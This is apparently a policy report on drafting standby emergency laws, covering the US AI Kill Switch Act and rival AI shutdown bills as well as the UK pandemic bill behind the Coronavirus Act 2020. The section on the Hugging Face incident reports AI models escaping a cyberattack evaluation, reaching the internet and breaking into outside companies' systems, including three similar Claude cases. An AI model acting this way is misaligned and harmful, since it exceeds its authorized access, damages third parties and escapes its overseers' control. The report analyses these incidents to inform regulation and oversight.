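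A company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill does not give the court a deadline or state whether the judges may suspend the order while they consider the petition. The bill also sets no end date for an order and has no sunset clause for the power itself. An order could therefore outlast the danger unless the secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down. The directions to British Steel, also made under a law with no sunset clause, were still in force after ten months.

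A company would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher maximum, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days, but one with $25 billion could afford to defy the order for far longer. The secretary can impose a fine only after notice and a hearing, so the government's quicker remedy might be to refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a district court to enforce the order. The bill creates no criminal offenses.

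One exception could undercut all of this. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The exception makes sense for a faulty report or a control that fails in a routine check, but as written, it also covers emergency orders. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency could take almost a month to repair it without penalty. Limiting the exception to the ordinary duties would fix this.

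### Would the bill have applied to the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI acknowledged its models' part the day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, according to DW.

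Every page of the copy of the bill that Lieu's office posted is stamped the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. If that copy matches the bill that Lieu filed, the drafters finished the whole text before the public knew of the incident, although the timing made the bill look like a response and Reason described concerns that it was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". They had a draft ready when Congress began paying attention, as John Kingdon's account of policy windows would recommend. They also had a week after the announcement to check the draft against what had happened, but the posted copy contains no changes from that week.

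A check would have been useful. The first case is the model that OpenAI had not released. It could count as a covered technology, because the $100 million computing test does not depend on release, but it had no outside customers and no revenue. On the narrow reading of the revenue condition, OpenAI would not be a covered company for that model, and the secretary could not order anything. On the broad reading, revenue from OpenAI's released products would bring the company under the law, and an order could cover its unreleased models too.

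The testing exclusion is a bigger obstacle. The break-in happened during an evaluation, and Anadolu Agency concludes that it would not necessarily have activated the law. The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left by the time they reached Hugging Face. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so OpenAI could say that the evaluation was still under way at that point.

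Even if the government won that argument, it would still have to show which kind of incident had occurred. The most likely kind is a loss of control, but the definition requires the system to pursue an unintended *goal*. OpenAI says the models were pursuing the objective the test had given them, by means nobody had approved. Thierer describes a system that was "directed to do something, and then did it". Government lawyers could answer that breaking into another company was itself a goal OpenAI never intended. That might persuade a judge, but the secretary should not have to depend on it in an emergency. A definition that also covered unauthorized actions would avoid this dispute.

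After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. A vendor had given the models internet access that they should not have had. All of these cases began in testing, so the bill may exclude the kind of incident that strengthened its sponsors' case. The bill could close this gap and still protect testers if it excluded only conduct whose effects stay inside the test environment.

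### Are the triggers, targets and decision-makers clear?

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, October 2026) that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

On the first point, the Kill Switch Act is clear enough, since it has the secretary of homeland security decide, through CISA. The criticism applies more to Congress as a whole, because competing proposals give the decision to a cabinet secretary, a judge or the company itself.

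It is less clear what an order would target. The bill's definition of an AI system includes both the underlying technology and any software or hardware that uses it to operate autonomously, so an order might apply to a model or to a single product built on it. This distinction matters a great deal when hundreds of businesses run their own services on one model. The bill also doesn't define "shut down". The term can't mean deleting the model, because the company must preserve the weights, but the company would need to know whether it must also stop using the model internally. A well-written order could settle this, but officials may not manage to write one in the first hours of an emergency.

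Klaassen and Frazier are most persuasive about when an order is justified. The text sets precise thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million, but the secretary would rarely need to rely on them because the categories of concealment and lost control are much easier to meet. Requiring that these cases also create a serious and immediate danger would narrow them while still letting the secretary act before anyone was hurt.

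### Other ways to write the power

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Because the company would be responsible for activating the switch, the bill avoids the question of when the government should act and reduces the risk that an official uses the power against a company for political reasons. But it doesn't address a company that doesn't want to shut down a profitable model, or that disagrees with the government about the danger, as Anthropic did in June.

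Under Anthropic's draft bill, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

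The Kill Switch Act would let an official act alone on fairly slight grounds, but only after an incident. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would let the government act on a warning, but only a grave one that it could prove to a judge. The draft also handles unreleased models better. The framework behind it applies to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, so it could cover a developer that had sold nothing.

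Charlie Bullock, whose 2024 survey examined the government's existing powers over AI, thinks the draft's shutdown power is significantly weaker than the one in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. That bill would also require risk management and audits. But Zvi reports in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Bullock sees a case for Anthropic's caution. Shutdown and rulemaking powers are the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes, and the June letter makes that concern hard to dismiss. A judge can hear an urgent request within hours, so requiring officials to make one need not cause much delay if they already have their evidence, and the delay may be a good thing if they don't.

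Emergency powers can also be part of a much larger scheme. *Model Legislation* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, lists them alongside permits based on private audits, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability and a dedicated government office. An earlier edition, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), also included emergency powers. The center invites congressional offices to use all or part of the text, but taking only the emergency clause would be risky. Without the permits and hardware monitoring, the government might have the power to stop a model but not know who was developing it or where the computers were.

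| Text | Trigger | Who decides | Power | Review | Expiry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | Secretary of homeland security, through CISA | Proportionate order, up to complete shutdown | Reconsideration by the secretary; federal appeals court | None | House bill, referred to committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company's own judgment | The company | The company activates its kill switch | – | – | Senate bill; attempt at fast passage failed on 16 September 2026 |
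| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Court order halting a model's release or use | A judge considers the case before any order | – | Private draft shared with members of Congress |
| Center for AI Policy's 2025 model act | – | – | Emergency powers within a wider permit system | – | – | Model act offered to congressional offices |

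The dashes mark details that Anews, Baker Botts and the center's summary do not give.

None of these texts is law. In August, Lieu called for his bill, H.R. 9917, to pass before the end of the year (Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). At the end of that month, the bill was in committee, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that there was no timetable for a vote on any of three AI bills in the Senate. The next day, Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent, and one senator objected. Proposals for suspending or shutting down dangerous AI systems had still not become law in late November, according to *United States*, an overview by Baker McKenzie lawyer Jonathan Tam.

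Two further proposals appeared that month. California's recommendations are dated 18 November, and Representative Don Beyer's outline of a SAFE AI Act followed a day later. Someone would still have to turn either into statutory text before a legislature could pass it.

### Passing the Kill Switch Act in an emergency

If Congress kept the Kill Switch Act as a standby bill and passed it on the second day of a crisis, only part of it would help. The power to issue orders would be available immediately, because the statute itself defines the companies, the technology and the incidents. The duty to maintain shutdown controls would have to wait for a rule, which the secretary has 90 days to write. Homeland Security would also have had no chance to settle by rule who was covered.

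The secretary could therefore order a company to suspend certain accounts or disable one dangerous capability, and then learn that the company had never built a way to do it. The practical options would then be to shut down the whole model or leave it running, which is roughly the position Anthropic was in on 12 June.

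## Who should write the text?

Some of the gaps in the AI Kill Switch Act are as much technical as legal. For example, the Act has no rule on whether a cloud company "operates" the models its customers run. A competent lawyer could have written one, but somebody had to notice the question first, and few people who write statutes know how companies run AI systems.

### How a policy becomes a draft bill

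In the UK, officials in a government department work out what a bill should do. The department's lawyers then send written instructions to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, whose specialist lawyers draft nearly all government bills. These drafters don't choose the policy, but their questions often reveal decisions that officials haven't yet made. If officials want a power to shut down dangerous AI systems, the drafter will want to know which minister holds it, what the minister must believe before using it, who receives the order and when the order ends. Officials may have to go back to ministers for the answers, so the draft usually goes through several versions.

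In the US, each chamber of Congress has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose attorneys draft confidentially for members and committees of both parties. A member can bring them an idea, a page of notes or a complete bill from a lobbyist, and they will put it into proper form and fit it to existing law. The bill carries the names of its sponsors, who do not have to disclose who wrote the first version.

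### What drafters need to know about AI

These offices can tell whether a clause is clear, but not whether a company could obey it. To write the clause on emergency orders, a drafter needs to know whether a developer can cut off one customer without cutting off the others, what a cloud company can see of the programs on its servers, and which copies keep running after the developer withdraws a model. The answers differ between companies and change over time.

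Government AI institutes could supply some of this knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test advanced models, sometimes before release. Their staff could check a draft trigger against incidents they have seen. They could also ask developers to demonstrate a partial shutdown before drafters rely on one.

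The institutes would find it harder to say how dangerous a model must be before the government may act. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control, according to Fatima Faisal Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. A trigger tied to an event, such as a model breaking into another company's computers, avoids part of this problem because investigators only have to establish what happened.

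The institutes also compete with AI companies for staff. A House discussion draft implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects salaries to strain that budget more than computing costs will, since running tests is comparatively cheap. CAISI would probably have to hire people from the companies it tests, so Khan wants rules on recusal and cooling-off periods.

### Government departments and legislators

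The recent AI texts that best show how different authors work are general AI proposals rather than standby bills, so they provide only indirect evidence about emergency law.

A bill is most likely to be introduced if a government department writes it, because the department's ministers have already agreed to the policy. Its officials also know which powers exist and who would have to use the new ones. British health officials worked with other departments on the pandemic influenza bill. But a department that writes the bill is drafting powers for itself. The US Treasury's proposal of September 2008, for example, would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions.

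Legislators have fewer staff, but they can publish and revise a draft without getting a whole government to agree. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, in early June 2026. On 23 July, they and four cosponsors introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act.

The bill had improved since the June draft, which identified companies by revenue and so would have exempted a laboratory with billions in investment but no revenue. The FRONTIER Act would instead apply its basic duties to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The sponsors also cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours. The Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, still has a revenue condition and a 15-day deadline.

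Obernolte and Trahan also added an emergency power. After a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company that built it. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. These limits are better than the Kill Switch Act's open-ended orders. But the public had no chance to comment on this power during those seven weeks, and it fits poorly with the rest of the bill. Developers would send incident reports to an under secretary who has no duty to pass them on. Only the outside verifiers of the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to refer a danger to the secretary.

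The sponsors also left out the June draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could still report a hidden danger to the government, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them.

### Outside drafters

Outsiders can write whatever they like and finish quickly because they need nobody's agreement. The Center for AI Policy, for example, wrote a model act, and Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, wrote a complete bill. Ball's bill would require large developers to publish their safety policies and would stop states from imposing certain rules on developers for three years.

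*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) handles some technical points better than the Kill Switch Act. It separates the developer of a model from the company that operates it for others, and it counts anyone who retrains an existing model as the developer of the new version. It also distinguishes a model that runs on the developer's own service from one whose weights anyone can download. Drafters need these distinctions to decide who should receive an emergency order.

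The draft also has mistakes that a professional would probably have caught. Two definitions are numbered 14, and the clause that ends the three-year period appears twice. Neither mistake would matter much in court. A more serious problem is that Ball's definition of catastrophic risk depends on the term "foundation model", which his list of definitions mentions but does not define.

Ball's bill excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. This allowance covers the first publication of company documents, where a month's delay would do little harm. The Kill Switch Act has a similar allowance that also covers emergency orders. Nothing suggests that one drafter copied the other, but anyone who builds a standby bill from existing texts needs to check the original purpose of each clause.

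An outside text also reflects its author's politics. Ball declares in his opening section that ordinary liability law suits AI better than licensing does. A legislator might want to use Ball's definitions without adopting that conclusion.

### OpenAI's blueprint

AI companies know the most about how their systems work. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. It proposed that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, that large developers hire independent auditors every year, and that Congress override state laws on the same risks. The blueprint is a policy framework that someone would still have to turn into statutory text. Khan's paper, published 16 days later, is an annotated copy of the blueprint with notes on what each provision would need in order to work.

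Some of OpenAI's proposals would cost it money and expose it to scrutiny, so the blueprint was more than an attempt to avoid regulation. But under the proposal, CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan observes that the check would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and she suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead.

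OpenAI could reply that no single agency should decide what the public may use, and that a slow agency should not be able to stop a release by doing nothing. Khan considers the first concern legitimate. Martijn Rasser's emergency orders would also lapse when officials miss a deadline, but those orders would start from a specific claim of danger. CAISI, by contrast, would be testing a new model to find out whether it was dangerous.

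Khan's main objection is that Congress could override state laws at once, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests. OpenAI specified the override far more fully than the measurements and definitions that the federal duties would need. It did not define "severe risk", on which several of the duties depend, or "critical safety incident", which companies would have to report. Khan compares this reporting duty with the one in the 2022 cyber incident reporting law, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

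If Congress used such a text during a crisis, it might therefore pass the part the company had finished and leave the protective part for later. The company may have left that part unfinished simply because a test for loss of control is much harder to write than a clause overriding state law, but the effect would be the same.

Companies could also influence the law after it passed. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with developers and use measurements that they supply. Khan considers this the most durable form of influence in the proposal, because whoever sets the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. She would let companies contribute, but would require that the methods be published and checked by independent experts, and would leave the final wording to the public body.

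Company authors do not all want the same law, since Anthropic's framework would let the government block a deployment.

### The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act

Public health has a longer record of outsiders drafting emergency law. On 4 October 2001, doctors diagnosed inhalational anthrax in a Florida man, one of five people who died after someone sent anthrax through the mail. Within days of the diagnosis, the general counsel of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, asked a law center run by Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities to draft a model act. The act was for state legislatures because the states hold most public health powers.

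The center's director, Lawrence Gostin, led the seven drafters. In *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*, Gostin (2002) recounts that they posted a first draft on 23 October, 19 days after the diagnosis, and a revised one on 21 December. They could work this quickly because Gostin was already drafting a broader public health act for a project that began in 1996, and experts had discussed state emergency powers at a conference in April 2001. The team also borrowed wording from existing state laws.

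The act would let a governor declare a public health emergency after a bioterrorist attack, or the appearance of a new or previously controlled disease, that was likely to kill or disable many people. Health officials could then take over or close facilities, order people to undergo tests or treatment, and isolate or quarantine those who refused. They would have to use the least restrictive means of confinement. A confined person could go to court and would have an appointed lawyer. People exercising the act's powers would be immune from liability unless they acted with gross negligence or willful misconduct.

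Several groups criticized the October draft. AIDS groups feared that officials could use it against people with HIV. The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, a libertarian doctors' group, complained that it "turns governors into dictators". On 1 November, health law teachers in the Boston area wrote to the center that the draft gave officials "lots of power and no standards for applying it".

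George Annas, a health law professor at Boston University, became one of the act's best-known opponents. He argued that bioterrorism was mainly a federal matter and that even a public health emergency need not require people to give up civil liberties. He also warned that health agencies the public could not trust or hold to account would be ineffective and dangerous. Annas (2007) was still making the case six years later in *Your liberty or your life*, where he called it a myth that controlling a pandemic requires the forced quarantines and compulsory examinations of the early twentieth century.

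The drafters changed several provisions in December:

| | October draft | December draft |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases covered | Critics feared it could reach HIV/AIDS and influenza | Bioterrorism, or a new, previously controlled or eradicated agent |
| How legislators could end an emergency | Two-thirds majority, after 60 days | Simple majority, at any time |
| Refusing vaccination or treatment | Criminal penalty | Isolation or quarantine if necessary, without a criminal penalty |

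Gostin writes that the team also removed the penalties for disobeying an isolation order. A commentary from FEE, a free-market advocacy group, disputes this and reports that people who refused quarantine or isolation could still face charges.

Gostin replied to Annas and the other critics that states and cities would probably be the first to detect and respond to an outbreak, whatever the federal government did. He argued that most people would cooperate, but that officials needed some power over those who would not. He also pointed out that many existing state laws gave a quarantined person fewer protections than the model act did, and that his team had refused requests from senior officials for a lower trigger.

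These are good answers to the claim that the act was simply a grab for power. Gostin is less convincing when he presents the December changes as the ordinary result of consultation. The team had always planned to revise the draft, but under the October version, a legislature would have had to wait two months to end a governor's emergency, and would then have needed a two-thirds majority. A state that had rushed to pass that version would have had a much worse law than the December one.

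Legislators took up the act quickly. In April 2002, CIDRAP's *State public health emergency bills getting favorable reception* reported proposals based at least partly on it in 32 states, six of which had passed one. By 1 October, Gostin counted bills in 36 states and the District of Columbia. He writes in one passage that 20 states and the District had passed bills, and in another that they had either enacted a version or would probably do so soon. The second account is safer because his list of the 20 states also describes them that way.

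Even that total does not show how many states adopted the quarantine powers, because it includes bills that took only part of the act. Other states used the text mainly to check their own laws, as the US health secretary had recommended, and the National Conference of State Legislatures produced a checklist for this purpose. A model act for AI emergencies could also help legislatures check their own laws, even if none passed it whole.

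The center stopped revising its text while states still needed advice. The December 2001 version was still the latest in May 2004, according to Lagay (2004). The Center for Public Health Law Research (2022) found that 21 states had passed laws restricting emergency health powers since January 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. These laws concerned emergency powers generally, so they do not show whether Gostin's drafting was good, but they suggest that legislators may reconsider such powers after people have lived under them.

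### Can authors hide their interests in an unread text?

Legislators and courts find the mistakes in an ordinary statute as people use it. A standby bill might go unread for years and then pass in an afternoon, so its author could, deliberately or not, include a clause that favors their own interests and that nobody notices before the bill becomes law.

None of these cases shows a self-serving clause that passed unnoticed during a crisis. Congress removed the Treasury's bar on court review, but that clause was easy to see and Congress had about two weeks. Legislators with only three hours would be less likely to notice a revenue threshold that happened to exclude one developer, or a definition of "testing" that covered most of what a laboratory does.

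Emergency legislation can favor the people who ask for it even when their intentions are good. The *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (Center for Law and the Public's Health, 2001) included an immunity clause for a reasonable purpose, since doctors and officials might hesitate in an emergency if they feared lawsuits. But the clause also favored the people who had asked for the act. According to its cover, the center wrote it for the CDC, to assist four associations, all of which represented state and local government. The people whom officials might quarantine had to make their case after the act was published.

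### Do the remedies work?

The easiest remedy is to disclose who wrote the text. Ball's name appears at the top of every page of his bill, so a legislator who receives a photocopy knows whose work it is. But one name would not reveal that a company had supplied a single definition. A standby bill should therefore come with a record of who proposed each important clause and who paid for the work. Funding can be complicated even when authors disclose it. The ACLU's *Q&A On the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* describes the model act as funded by a CDC grant, while Gostin credits the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation with funding the drafting and the CDC with supporting his center.

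Disclosure can also draw attention to the author instead of the text. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*, a critic of the act found it noteworthy that one of its drafters had worked closely with Hillary Clinton's health care task force. Knowing this didn't help legislators judge whether the quarantine clause was sound.

A second remedy is to include an opponent on the drafting team, such as a lawyer whose job is to argue against each power and show how a minister might misuse it. The Boston teachers did something similar from outside, in a letter that reached Gostin's team seven weeks before the December draft. An opponent on the team could have raised the two-thirds rule before anyone published it. One lawyer probably isn't enough for an AI bill, because a civil liberties lawyer and a developer's lawyer would look for different faults. The drafters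 could also ignore both, so the lawyers' unresolved objections should go to legislators with the bill. There is little evidence about how well this would work for AI.

There is better evidence for review by the people who would have to obey the orders. The *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act transmittal letter* (Center for Law and the Public's Health, 2001), sent with the December draft, presented both versions of the act as a way to promote discussion among interested parties. By then, AIDS groups had persuaded the drafters to narrow the range of diseases. For an AI bill, the reviewers should include developers, cloud companies, and the hospitals and utilities that depend on AI models.

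Developers who review the draft have reasons to exaggerate. A developer may claim that it cannot suspend a group of accounts without shutting down the whole model, because a government that believes this will hesitate to issue an order. Officials should ask for such claims in writing and have CAISI or the AI Security Institute test them on the company's actual systems before the drafters decide what the bill should require.

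## What happened when a government had an emergency bill ready?

When COVID-19 reached the UK in early 2020, the government already had a draft emergency bill for a pandemic. The health department had been preparing it since 2017 with the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that coordinated emergency planning. Ministers used the draft as the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020, which became law on 25 March 2020.

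The draft helped officials produce a long and complicated law quickly. But they had prepared it for influenza, assuming the disease would spread through the population whatever the government did. The draft gave ministers no power to order people to stay at home, and they used an older statute for the lockdown in England.

### What Exercise Cygnus found

Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, ran Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health service, local emergency planning groups and six prisons. They acted as if the country were in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could affect half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. In the scenario, a vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived. Ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis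 committee.

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) found that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. One of its four main findings concerned legislation. Participants had listed the legal changes they would want in such an emergency, and the list showed how many statutory restrictions could hinder a response. The agency recommended reviewing the legal options, including ministers' existing powers. It also suggested using input from every department to prepare legislation that could be "quickly tailored and amended to suit the live situation".

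Katharine Hammond, the director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, had reached a similar view by the end of the exercise. According to her witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), she emailed a colleague to ask for a "'pick and mix' Pandemic Bill drafted and sitting on the stocks", so that ministers could move quickly whichever policy they chose. The health department had implied that it already had some of the text, but Hammond expected that it would not satisfy parliamentary counsel.

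The exercise probably influenced what went into the bill. By week seven of a pandemic, it is too late to keep the disease out, and the UK government's *UK pandemic preparedness* (2020) acknowledges that Cygnus was not designed to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission. Participants therefore had much more reason to ask for laws that would help hospitals, councils and mortuaries cope with large numbers of sick and dead people than for laws that would stop people from infecting each other.

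### Three years of preparation

On 21 February 2017, the prime minister, Theresa May, chaired a meeting at which ministers agreed to improve the country's readiness for pandemic influenza. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, chaired by Hammond and a health department official, first met on 29 March. The draft bill was one part of its program, which also covered healthcare, adult social care, staff absence in essential industries and managing a large number of deaths. Departments had until mid-May to plan their work and then a year to deliver it.

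The bill took longer than that. In March 2018, officials asked ministers to approve a second phase to complete the clauses for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland and write the supporting documents. The board met 12 times between March 2017 and November 2018, about once every eight weeks. It is unclear how many versions of the bill the drafters produced in that time or afterwards.

Brexit then interrupted most of the program. Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, needed so many staff that Hammond's team told ministers in January 2019 that it would pause the great majority of its other work. It continued two pieces of pandemic work, the bill and the planning for excess deaths. Wormald (2023), in *Sixth Witness Statement of Sir Christopher Stephen Wormald*, confirms on behalf of the health department that the department worked on the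 bill during 2019 and had a draft in January 2020.

The rest of the program fell behind. By January 2020 the board had completed the draft bill and some of the work on excess deaths, but not the surge plans for health and social care or the review of the national pandemic strategy, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024). In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. The government, in an account updated that November, said it had accepted all 22 recommendations and taken action on each. Both statements may be accurate, since officials can start an action without finishing it, but the Inquiry's figure is more useful.

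Officials may have found the bill easier to finish because a small group of lawyers and policy staff could write it without buying equipment or training anyone. The draft dealt with English councils' duty to assess people's care needs, but nobody had finished planning how the care system would manage in a pandemic. An AI emergency bill could also get ahead of practical preparation if lawyers finished drafting a shutdown power before anyone had tested whether companies could carry one out.

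### The January draft and the March bill

The Inquiry has published the contents list of the *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020), a draft dated 21 January 2020, before the UK had confirmed a case of COVID-19. The draft had 22 clauses and seven schedules and was close to complete. Its front page already had a statement that the bill was compatible with human rights, with a space for the name of the minister who would make it. A few points remained open. Square brackets in one heading suggest that the drafters had not settled whether a clause on registering nurses would apply in Scotland.

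The government introduced the Coronavirus Bill in the House of Commons on 19 March. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Coronavirus Bill Explanatory Notes* (2020) list 87 clauses, almost four times as many as in the January draft.

Most of the January draft appears to have survived in the March bill. Six of the draft's 22 clauses covered definitions and formal matters such as the bill's title and when it would expire. Fourteen of the other 16 have a counterpart in the March bill with the same or a very similar heading. The remaining two, both on the early release of prisoners, were dropped. About 55 of the 70 clauses in the main part of the March bill had no counterpart in the January draft. This comparison relies on headings, so it does not show how much the drafters rewrote inside each clause.

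| Subject | Draft of 21 January | Bill of 19 March |
|---|---|---|
| Health and care staff | Emergency registration of nurses and other health professionals, and of pharmacists in Northern Ireland | Kept; social workers and emergency volunteers added |
| Mental health law | Temporary changes in England, Wales and Northern Ireland | Kept; Scotland added |
| Legal claims against health staff | Indemnity for pandemic-related work | Kept |
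| Care assessments | Changes for the health service and councils in England | Kept; Scotland added |
| Deaths | Registration, cremation certificates, and deaths in custody in Northern Ireland | Kept; inquests without juries and powers over the transport and storage of bodies added |
| Schools and childcare | Temporary closure | Kept; a power to keep education and childcare going added |
| Prisoners | Early release | Dropped |
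| Infectious people and public gatherings | Nothing | New powers |
| Elections, courts, sick pay and food supply | Nothing | New provisions |

Little in the 14 surviving clauses is specific to influenza. A hospital with a third of its nurses off sick needs replacements whichever virus made them ill. The General Medical Council, which registers doctors, could already bring retired doctors back in an emergency, and the draft extended similar powers to the bodies that register nurses, midwives and paramedics. The UK government's *Coronavirus bill* (2020), a summary of the bill's likely effects, estimated that about 6,400 people who had recently left these professions might return. Another 30,600 final-year students could register early if all of them were willing.

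The same summary shows that officials had worked out in detail when and how to use some of the powers. Its entry on pharmacists in Northern Ireland estimates that the power would be needed about four weeks before the peak of the outbreak, and explains that it would start with a letter from the health department to the pharmacists' registrar.

Some of the additions, such as the postponement of the elections due on 7 May 2020, responded to circumstances that no one could have predicted in 2017. But anyone planning for a severe pandemic could have foreseen that it would disrupt *some* election, and the January draft had no general power to postpone one. The March bill had ten clauses on elections and related votes. It also had five on video and audio links in court, which would have been needed in an influenza pandemic too.

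The influenza plan centered on staff shortages, yet the January draft did nothing to increase the number of social workers. The March bill allowed former social workers to return. According to the summary of effects, about 8,200 people had left the English register in the previous two years. The bill also gave volunteers in health and social care a right to unpaid leave from their jobs for up to four weeks in any 16-week period, with some compensation for lost income.

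Hammond and Sweeney (2020), in *Covid-19*, a note to colleagues dated 9 March, report that departments also had to confirm that the measures they had left out of the influenza bill were still unnecessary, and list anything else they would need in a reasonable worst case for the new virus. They could do this quickly only because earlier officials had considered those measures and decided against them. A record of rejected ideas can therefore be useful in an emergency.

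### From preparation to Royal Assent

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | Exercise Cygnus; Hammond suggests a ready-made bill |
| 29 March 2017 | The Readiness Board meets for the first time and oversees work on the bill |
| March 2018 | Officials ask to complete the bill in a second phase |
| January 2019 | Brexit planning halts most pandemic work, but the bill continues |
| 21 January 2020 | Date on the draft influenza bill |
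| 9 March 2020 | Officials are adapting the bill for COVID-19 and want Royal Assent by 31 March |
| 19 March 2020 | The government introduces the Coronavirus Bill |
| 25 March 2020 | Royal Assent |

The preparation took almost three years from the board's first meeting, but Royal Assent came sixteen days after the note of 9 March and only six days after the bill was introduced. Parliament finished its work six days ahead of the government's target.

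The bill needed agreement from four governments as well as from Parliament. Health is largely a matter for the devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Hammond and Sweeney wanted people across the UK to feel that the law treated them equitably. By 9 March, ministers and officials in all three devolved governments had discussed the proposed clauses. Such negotiations can take longer than writing the text. It probably helped that officials from the devolved governments had been attending the Readiness Board since 2017.

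### Why the lockdown came from a different law

On 26 March, the day after the Coronavirus Act became law, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, made regulations that required people in England to stay at home unless they had a reasonable excuse to go out. He made them under Part 2A of the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which gives ministers power to make regulations against the spread of infection, rather than under the new Act. In the terms used here, the 1984 Act was a standing power and the regulations were delegated legislation. The legal blog ObiterJ (2025) notes that ministers kept using Part 2A throughout the pandemic, even when Parliament could meet.

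The drafters of the influenza bill may have left out a lockdown clause because they knew the power already existed. Public Health England had told departments to set out their existing powers, and according to the notes to the March bill, it omits some necessary powers because they were already in statute. So the missing clause does not by itself prove an oversight, at least for England.

The March bill had to give ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland new powers to make public health regulations, because existing law varied between parts of the UK. The January draft had no such clauses. If its drafters had been planning for restrictions on daily life throughout the UK, they would probably have noticed that these two governments lacked the power to impose them.

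Britain's official risk assessments treated influenza as the only disease likely to cause a national pandemic. In the 2019 assessment's scenarios, influenza killed up to 820,000 people, while a new infectious disease of another kind killed only 200. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, accepted at the Covid-19 Inquiry that by 2020 there had been no debate about isolating large numbers of people in a pandemic. The department had paused its work on quarantine in East Asia while it dealt with other priorities.

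Hammond's evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry records a suggestion at the ministers' meeting of February 2017 that the government consider asking people outside essential services to stay at home to limit transmission. Neither the resulting program nor the January draft developed this into a legal power. In oral evidence reported by The Independent, Hammond accepted that planners had not considered national lockdowns or lengthy school closures, although the draft did include a clause on closing schools temporarily.

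Wormald defends the focus on influenza. He argues that plans for one respiratory disease are relevant to others, and that the planners did not underestimate the scale of the threat, because their influenza scenario involved more deaths than COVID-19 caused. He is right about the scale, and the 14 surviving clauses support his point about overlap. But the planners had assumed that the government could not prevent most infections, so they wrote a bill for dealing with the consequences of a pandemic. In March 2020, ministers also wanted to slow the pandemic down.

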